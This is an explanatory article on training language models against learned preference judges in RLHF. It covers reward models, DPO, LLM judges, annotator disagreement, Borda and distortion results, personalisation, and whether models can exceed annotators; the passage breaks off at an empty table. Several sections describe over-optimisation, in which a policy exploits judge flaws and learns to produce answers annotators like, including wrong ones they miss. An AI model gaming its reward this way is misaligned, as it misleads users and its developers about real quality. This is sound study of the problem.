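# Ceilings and over-optimisation when models are trained against learned preference judges

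## How a preference judge is trained and used

A newly pre-trained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Much of that training depends on a score for each answer. A program can score a sum or a piece of code but not a condolence letter or advice about a job offer, and paying a person to read every answer produced in training would cost far too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model, the preference judge, to predict them, and use its predictions as the score. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

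A preference judge imitates annotators, the people who compared or rated answers to produce its training data. Their choices are an imperfect guide to what users want, so their judgement may set a ceiling on how good a model trained against the judge can become. Training can also go too far and lead to over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

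### From comparisons to a reward model

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their work produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

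The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors wrote. The resulting model served as the reference policy. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Optimisation starts from the reference policy, and developers measure change against it.

The team then sampled several responses to the same prompt and asked annotators to rank them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the main reason for collecting preferences is that comparing is easier than writing; people can often say which of two poems is better when they could write neither. Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when they shuffled all the pairs into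 a single dataset, the judge overfitted after one pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together as one training example.

The judge in this recipe is a reward model. It is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, gives way to one that outputs a single number r for a prompt and response. To connect that number to the annotators' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

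P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average log-loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all pairs. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap. Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A matches the observed frequency, so a gap of 1 is the best fit when 73 annotators in 100 choose A. Because the gap reflects only how often annotators prefer A, a small improvement that most people notice can produce the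 same gap as a large one over which they disagree. This matters when developers pool labels from people with different tastes.

The absolute level of the reward means nothing either. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, it was the average score of the answers the contractors wrote.

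### Optimising against the judge

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but a user who sees only the selected responses is in effect dealing with a new policy.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far that new policy has moved. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

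KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If every response that the new policy gives is 20 times as likely as it was under the old one, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n. If every possible response is ranked by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, a single random draw is uniformly distributed, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws. The average of log u over those draws is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is about 3.2 nats at n = 64, about 5.9 at n = 1,000, and only about 10 at n = 60,000 samples per prompt.

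The formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is a fair assumption for a long essay but a poor one for a yes-or-no answer.

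Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy writes a response, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. They also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

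The coefficient β sets how much the reward must rise to offset each nat of KL divergence from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the judge was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β, which is why theorists call it exponentially tilted. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. So when β is low enough, a small mistake by the judge about which response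 is better can determine nearly everything the policy does on that prompt.

KL divergence is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. KL divergence includes any drift in the weights, even in directions that don't affect the reward, so ten nats of PPO is not the same amount of optimisation as ten nats of best-of-n.

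Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the tilted solution and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a log-loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

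−log σ( β · log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

The developer minimises the DPO loss directly on the annotators' pairs, without fitting a reward model first or sampling new responses during training. The judge is now implicit in the policy, and the reward it gives a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that response's probability. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single number per response explains people's choices.

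### Judges that write a verdict

A newer kind of judge is a language model that reads the responses and grades or compares them in text. Some developers prompt a capable model with grading instructions. Others train an LLM judge, which can learn from the same data as a reward model. *RRC* (2026), for example, used 40,500 comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset to train both reward models and LLM judges. The reward models learned only from which response the annotator preferred, while the LLM judges also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

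Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward, so the developer has to convert the text into a number. A common method is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one at a time. The developer then combines the results into one reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Another method is to have the judge compare pairs of responses. LLM judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) shows the judge each pair once in each order and drops tied responses from training.

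Language models can also replace the annotators. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, two models write candidate responses, a third picks the better one, and the judge learns from those picks. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but such a judge predicts another model's preferences, which may not match people's.

By 2026, much reinforcement learning no longer uses a learned judge. Where a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a test on a piece of code, developers use the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward model. The guide acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness cannot be made checkable. Its quality depends on things like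 tone, clarity and taste, which have no reference answer.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured what a developer would lose by relying on checkable tasks alone. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimiser and no KL penalty, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The two main copies scored about the same on a set of mathematics problems, with 79.8% for the one trained on mathematics with an automatic checker and 79.2% for the one trained on chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the copy trained with the checker won 29.9% of comparisons and the copy trained with the reward model won 61.2%. More checkable data did not close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored 30.3%. Replacing the checker with the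 reward model on the same mathematics problems added only 4.4 points, which shows that the prompts mattered as well as the reward.

An LLM judge also decided who won on AlpacaEval 2, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the two judges share, most likely for longer and more heavily formatted answers. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the reward model's copy still led by 77.0% to 62.8% after a correction for length and formatting. Length and formatting are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the result doesn't show how far human readers would agree.

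### What people want, what annotators report, what the judge predicts

In descriptions of RLHF, the phrase "human preferences" conflates three different targets: what people want from the model, what annotators say they prefer when they compare two responses on a screen, and what the judge predicts annotators will say. Only the judge's prediction enters the training objective.

Annotators' reports can miss what people want. The InstructGPT annotators had not written the prompts they worked on, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that they may have misread what the user was after. Annotators were also told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team said it really cared about. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, annotators rated the final model's output highly,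 while researchers thought it fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions and constant feedback, until annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. This brought the labels into line with what the researchers wanted, but the people who read summaries may want something else.

The judge can also mispredict the annotators. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. These figures are for ordinary responses of the kind the annotators had seen. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that score unusually well, and the judge may have been trained on few or no responses like these.

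The two errors produce different failures. When the judge predicts annotators badly, the policy can drift into output that any annotator would reject at a glance. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. More labels, or labels on the new outputs, can correct this. When annotators' reports miss what people want, even a judge that predicts those reports perfectly does not help. The policy learns to produce answers that annotators like, including wrong answers that they fail to catch, and the same people will endorse those answers again if asked for more labels. Testing on new prompts does not expose either problem if the same judge scores the outputs, because its scores rise on those prompts too.

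Experiments on over-optimisation need a stand-in for true quality, because human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter judge from InstructGPT, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The small model's score, which the policy trains on, is the proxy reward. The large model's score, which the policy never trains on, is the gold reward and counts as true quality in the experiment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same design with LLM judges in both roles. Researchers can then measure gold reward as often as they like while the proxy reward rises. The design also removes one of the two errors, the gap between what annotators report and what is wanted, because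 the large model always labels the response with the higher gold reward as the better one. Any loss of gold reward therefore comes from the small model's failure to predict the labels.

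## Averaging over annotators who disagree

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, one large reward model labels every pair, so the labels never reflect differences in preference between annotators. Human annotators do disagree, for example when one wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one. Developers usually pool their labels and train the judge without data on which annotator gave each label. The judge can then predict the pooled labels well and still lead the policy to produce answers that serve people badly on average.

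### What the judge learns from a split vote

The gap in reward between two responses reflects only how often annotators prefer one to the other. If a share p prefers A to B, and d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the slope of the average log-loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, at d = log(p / (1 − p)). A 60% majority for A therefore produces a gap of 0.41, however strongly its members prefer A.

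Optimisation then exaggerates the split. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. The exponentially tilted policy gives A 60% of the time at a KL coefficient of 1, but 98% of the time at 0.1. Even the match at 1 depends on the equal start. If the reference policy gives A only 20% of the time, the trained policy gives it 27% of the time at the same coefficient. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the reference policy itself. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the term preference collapse when strong optimisation concentrates the policy on a few favoured responses and amplifies majority views.

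### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the judge. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator had in mind, and momentary lapses of judgement.

A judge that gives each response a single score can match the vote exactly when there are two responses, but usually cannot match every pairwise vote when there are three or more, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the comparison set, where a response ties with itself.

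The proof needs only the slope of the loss. Let p(a, c) be the share of annotators who prefer a to c, and assume unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs. Raising r(a) slightly changes the total loss in proportion to

Σ over c of [ σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c) ]

At the best fit this sum is zero for every response a. The judge may be wrong about individual pairs, but the win rates it predicts for a must add up to the win rates a really has. Dividing by the number of responses gives

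Borda(a) = average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c))

The right-hand side applies the same strictly increasing function to each response's reward, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far this can depart from average benefit. Annotators compare three responses without any noise:

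| Response | Value to annotators | Mean utility | Votes | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% over b, 60% over c | 0.57 |
| b | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% over a, 90% over c | 0.60 |
| c | 2 to all of them | 2.0 | 40% over a, 10% over b | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest mean utility and wins both of its votes, but the judge gives b the highest reward because b beats c so heavily. If c is removed from the dataset, the judge ranks a above b. The order of two responses therefore depends on which other responses annotators saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as a separate response to be compared against. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are close to others, but the developer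 must decide what counts as close.

Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, the judge then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. Under this rule, response a ranks first in the table.

These results apply to a judge that can give every response its own score. A real reward model must score all responses with one set of parameters, which can introduce further errors. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a linear scoring rule on fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked response.

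Borda ranking agrees with mean utility if annotators differ only through independent errors that have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Pooling then cancels the errors. Borda ranking fails when the differences are systematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the students who need the grant lose information that matters a great deal to them.

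The same team measured the effect on real data. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a judge trained on the combined data is not given the criterion behind each label. The team tested judges on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful output. A judge trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. The combined judge recognised the helpful answers 68.2% of the time, but preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

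Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the judge output a range of possible scores for each response. A response that scores well on one criterion and badly on the other gets a wide range. When the researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of this range, the rate at which the judge preferred harmful responses fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. The method did not require telling the judge which criterion applied to which pair.

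### How often annotators disagree, and why

Agreement can be lower than the 73% among InstructGPT's annotators. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites rates as low as about 65% in earlier work. Very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average. An agreement rate of 73% could mean that every pair splits annotators 84 to 16, or that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, about half of the dataset has no majority preference to learn.

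Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at individual labels in two datasets of mostly real user requests. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this measure, 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2 were contested. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who used it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

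Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. The most common was length, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous prompts each contributed to between 20% and 32% of disagreements. Errors in a response, which one annotator might catch and another miss, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The samples are small and assigning the categories takes judgement, but the results are evidence against attributing most disagreement to carelessness.

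Reward models do not detect when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested whether a small gap in reward could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored 0.49 and 0.40. If anything, the reward gaps were slightly larger on contested pairs.

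This seems to conflict with the derivation above, in which an evenly split vote produces a gap of zero. Training only on majority labels makes a 60–40 split look the same as a unanimous vote, but that doesn't seem to explain the conflict, since models trained on every individual label did no better. The conflict probably arises because the derivation assumes unlimited labels for each pair, whereas a real judge has to predict the split on new pairs from the text alone. It can learn that people tend to like longer answers without learning when they will disagree about length.

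LLM judges behave in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues prompted one that could declare a tie, and on MultiPref it named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply with a sensitive request or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%.

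Judges that predict a distribution of scores are somewhat better at identifying pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues' version reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which response annotators chose. It can flag some divisive pairs for separate treatment but is far too weak to find most of them reliably.

### A lukewarm majority and a committed minority

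Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Sixty per cent of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other forty per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. B's mean utility is 0.70, nearly twice A's 0.36.

If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins with 60% of the vote. The judge predicts this vote perfectly, so it gives A the higher reward, and as the KL penalty shrinks, the policy comes to produce A every time.

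Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, however, and they waver most when two responses seem about equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry choices. Someone who values the responses at u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability σ(β · (u(A) − u(B))). Here β measures how consistent people's choices are and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient, for which the literature uses the same letter. In the example, the votes come out as follows:

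| β | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | Total vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At β = 5, the better response, B, wins by a clear margin because the majority only slightly prefers A and chooses B more than a third of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B. A wins once β exceeds about 16.

Noise helps because it makes a person's voting pattern depend on how much they care. The logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4 near its midpoint, so for small differences A's share of the vote is roughly ½ + (β/4) × (mean utility of A − mean utility of B). Adding up votes is then almost the same as adding up utilities. As β grows, even mild preferences fall on the flat ends of the curve and produce near-certain votes. Intense preferences can't make those votes much more certain,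 so the information about intensity disappears.

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which implies a β of about 4.6 and would put B safely ahead. But their figure is an illustration, not a measurement, so it doesn't establish which row of the table is realistic. The model also assumes that people are consistent only when they care. An annotator who always picks the shorter answer out of habit is highly consistent but may hardly care which one they get. This is a serious weakness in the argument because length is the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

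### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as distortion. For each population, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that the training method produces. Distortion is this ratio in the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest average utility available. In the noiseless example above, training on votes gives an average utility of 0.36 where 0.70 was available, a ratio of 1.9.

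Some distortion is unavoidable. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that noiseless comparisons cannot identify the response with the higher mean utility. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half of the population and −1 to the other half, B is better on average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, A is better. The vote is 50–50 in both cases. Gölz and colleagues proved a similar limit for noisy choices. In their construction, a small minority values one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others slightly above 0. They balance the group sizes so that every vote is a tie, so no method can find the best response when each annotator supplies one comparison.

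The team compared standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does without a single score for each response. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that more annotators prefer. The trained policy is the equilibrium, one that no rival policy beats on average. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a by equal margins, it mixes all three equally, whereas a reward model has to put them on a single scale. For utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited data, the worst cases are roughly these when β is large:

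| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per annotator | β/2 | β/2 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. With a KL limit, the benchmark is the best policy that stays within the same distance of the reference policy. At β = 4.6, the exact formula guarantees that Nash learning has a distortion of at most 2.34, which means it achieves at least 43% of the achievable average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, the guarantee is a distortion of at most 5.5, or about 18% of that utility.

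Nash learning attains the best bound because the trained policy must not lose a vote to any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. This limits how much worse than that policy it can be. Nash learning can still miss the best response. In the two-response example at β = 20 with no KL limit, A wins the vote, so Nash learning chooses A, as RLHF does.

The exponential result for RLHF arises when the judge's training comparisons mostly involve a response that the policy can rarely produce. In an example with three responses, c is popular and appears in nearly all the comparisons, while a and b are rare. Most people get a small benefit from a and none from b, but a tiny minority loves b. The training data compares a and b almost entirely with c, so their scores depend on how often they beat c. The minority reliably chooses b over c, which can give b a higher score than a,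 although a is far better on average. This error would be harmless if the policy could produce c. But if the reference policy almost never gives c, the KL limit leaves the policy to choose between a and b, and it picks b.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (again including Haghtalab) answered much of that question by analysing RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards. They found that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, and is not inherent in RLHF. Over a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. If no response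 is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The source of the comparisons may therefore matter more to a developer than the choice between RLHF and Nash learning. B stays small when annotators compare samples from the reference policy, but it may not when the developer reuses a public dataset of other models' answers.

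An upper bound of 2.34 means that the worst-case loss cannot exceed that figure for any population that fits the model. A lower bound shows only that some population reaches a given loss, and the proofs use populations constructed for that purpose. Neither bound estimates the loss in a real chatbot, which nobody can calculate without knowing people's utilities. The analysis also assumes that a utility of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another, and it judges policies only by average utility, so a policy could score well and still fail the same minority on every prompt.

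### Personalised judges

Another option is to personalise, giving each person the response they prefer instead of finding the best compromise for everyone. In the two-response example, giving A to the people who prefer it and B to the others yields a mean utility of 0.76. That is more than double the result of the noiseless vote, but only 0.06 better than giving everyone B. Personalisation also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is comparing how strongly different people feel, because it needs only each person's own ranking.

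Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want caveats, the minority loses out on that feature. But with three independent features that each split 60–40, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that annotators are disproportionately Western, educated speakers of English, so even the majority in the data may not be a majority of users. As evidence that personalisation works, she cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark.

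Few users will label thousands of pairs, so researchers train one shared judge and give it a short description of each user. Pitis and colleagues tested judges that receive such context as text. They found that a user profile inferred from as few as 16 to 32 expressed preferences could be applied to a range of new comparisons. They also generated more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer, and existing models sometimes failed to take full account of that context. Training on these examples helped considerably. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the researchers chose clear-cut cases, which made them rather easy, whereas real users' preferences are likely to be less clear-cut.

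Pitis and colleagues also proved that the error of such a judge is at most the error in predicting preferences once the context is known plus the error from inferring the wrong context. Personalisation reduces the disagreement that a judge has to average over, but it introduces the second kind of error. A judge that mistakes a beginner for an expert will reward answers that the beginner can't follow. Such mistakes are hard to detect with only a few labels from each user.

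Personalisation has other risks even when the judge predicts the user's preferences correctly. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation as dangers, and proposes letting models adapt to individuals only within safety limits that apply to everyone. She also claims that personalisation helps minorities without making anyone else worse off. That is plausible for length, tone and technical depth, but it fails for requests that could harm other people. It is also doubtful when annotators disagree because some of them missed an error. A judge tailored to a user who overlooks mistakes would learn to reward those mistakes, so the case for personalisation is much stronger for style than for accuracy.

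A developer can train a few judges for groups with similar preferences, as a middle option between one judge for everyone and one for each person. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use them, such as showing the user more than one answer or choosing the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. This needs less data per person than training individual judges, but people who fit none of the groups still get answers based on a compromise between other people's preferences.

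## Can a model exceed the annotators who judged it?

If a judge learns from people who overlook mistakes, a policy trained against it may seem unable to become much better than those people. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed the underlying worry in an August 2024 post, quoted by Willison (2024), that called the reward model "just a vibe check". A Go program can learn from winning and losing, but a reward model gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters tend to like, and an answer can look good to raters without solving the problem.

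The errors that annotators share set a ceiling on the policy, but their writing ability and individual accuracy as judges do not.

### Judging is easier than writing

Karpathy's post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, also explains that this kind of training helps despite its flaws because people can often pick the best answer when they couldn't have written it. Suppose a mediocre poet writes 64 drafts, and a reader who can't write poetry can always tell which is best. The chosen draft will on average be better than about 98% of what the poet writes.

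Stiennon and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020, with models that are small by later standards. Annotators compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts, and preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback wrote longer summaries than the people did, but annotators still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. They gave 45% of its summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human ones.

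The training objective for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and it pushes the model to reproduce the bad examples along with the good ones. Training on comparisons teaches the model which examples are better.

The result is limited, though, because Reddit users, not the annotators, wrote the human summaries. The team could not afford to collect an equally large set of high-quality summaries for the models to imitate. The trained models beat the Reddit summaries, but the annotators might have written better ones. The annotators also judged the comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether a model exceeded their judgement.

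Judging work can be as hard as producing it. Someone who needs a million lines of complicated code may be no more able to check it than to write it. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes two responses. One is to train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems' work. The other is to train a model on tasks that people can evaluate and rely on it to apply what it learns to tasks they can't.

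### Pooling independent errors

Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each annotator picks it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three annotators, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. Accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it requires each voter to be right more than half the time.

A judge that generalises well across similar pairs can learn the majority's preference from one label per pair, because with enough data the reward gap between two responses has the same sign as that preference. Strong optimisation then exaggerates the majority preference, which overrides a minority when annotators differ in taste but removes mistakes when they disagree because some of them erred.

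Stiennon and colleagues tested pooling annotators' votes on part of their training data. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the annotators' errors were independent, the majority should have agreed 81% of the time. But the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, so nobody could match them perfectly. If we also allow for errors in the researchers' labels, independent errors would produce about 78% agreement, close to the observed 77%. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different subsets of the data. It also cannot detect errors that annotators and researchers share, since those count as agreement.

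Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the same effect in models that imitate people without any preference judge. They say a model transcends its training data if it earns a higher average reward than the best expert who contributed to it. A model that perfectly reproduces the mix of experts' choices can't do this, because it earns the average of their rewards, which is never more than the best expert earns.

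Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely output, avoids this problem. Near zero, the model always gives its most likely output, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. The team proved that this is enough for transcendence in two idealised cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the second, each expert is right within one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area.

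They then trained small models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The training data gave the moves as text, without the rules or any player's rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on, which the team attributes to a lack of diversity in the data.

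*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of fictional facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the false answers were spread over many alternatives and the true answer was the most common. Preference labels do not have this advantage, because an annotator who compares two responses can be wrong in only one way. All the wrong votes go to the same response, so annotators who are right only 20% of the time would produce a majority for the wrong one.

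Abreu and colleagues also point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform them if people write more about what they know, as lawyers do about law. For two experts, the team proved that a model can outperform them only if each tends to contribute more on the questions he or she answers better. An annotator who labels whatever pair comes next doesn't contribute more on familiar subjects, so a developer would have to arrange this, for instance by sending legal questions to lawyers.

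### Errors that annotators share

Suppose that on 80% of pairs each annotator is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On the other 20%, the worse response has some feature that most people like, such as a confident tone, and each annotator is right only 30% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| Votes per pair | Ordinary pairs | Biased pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
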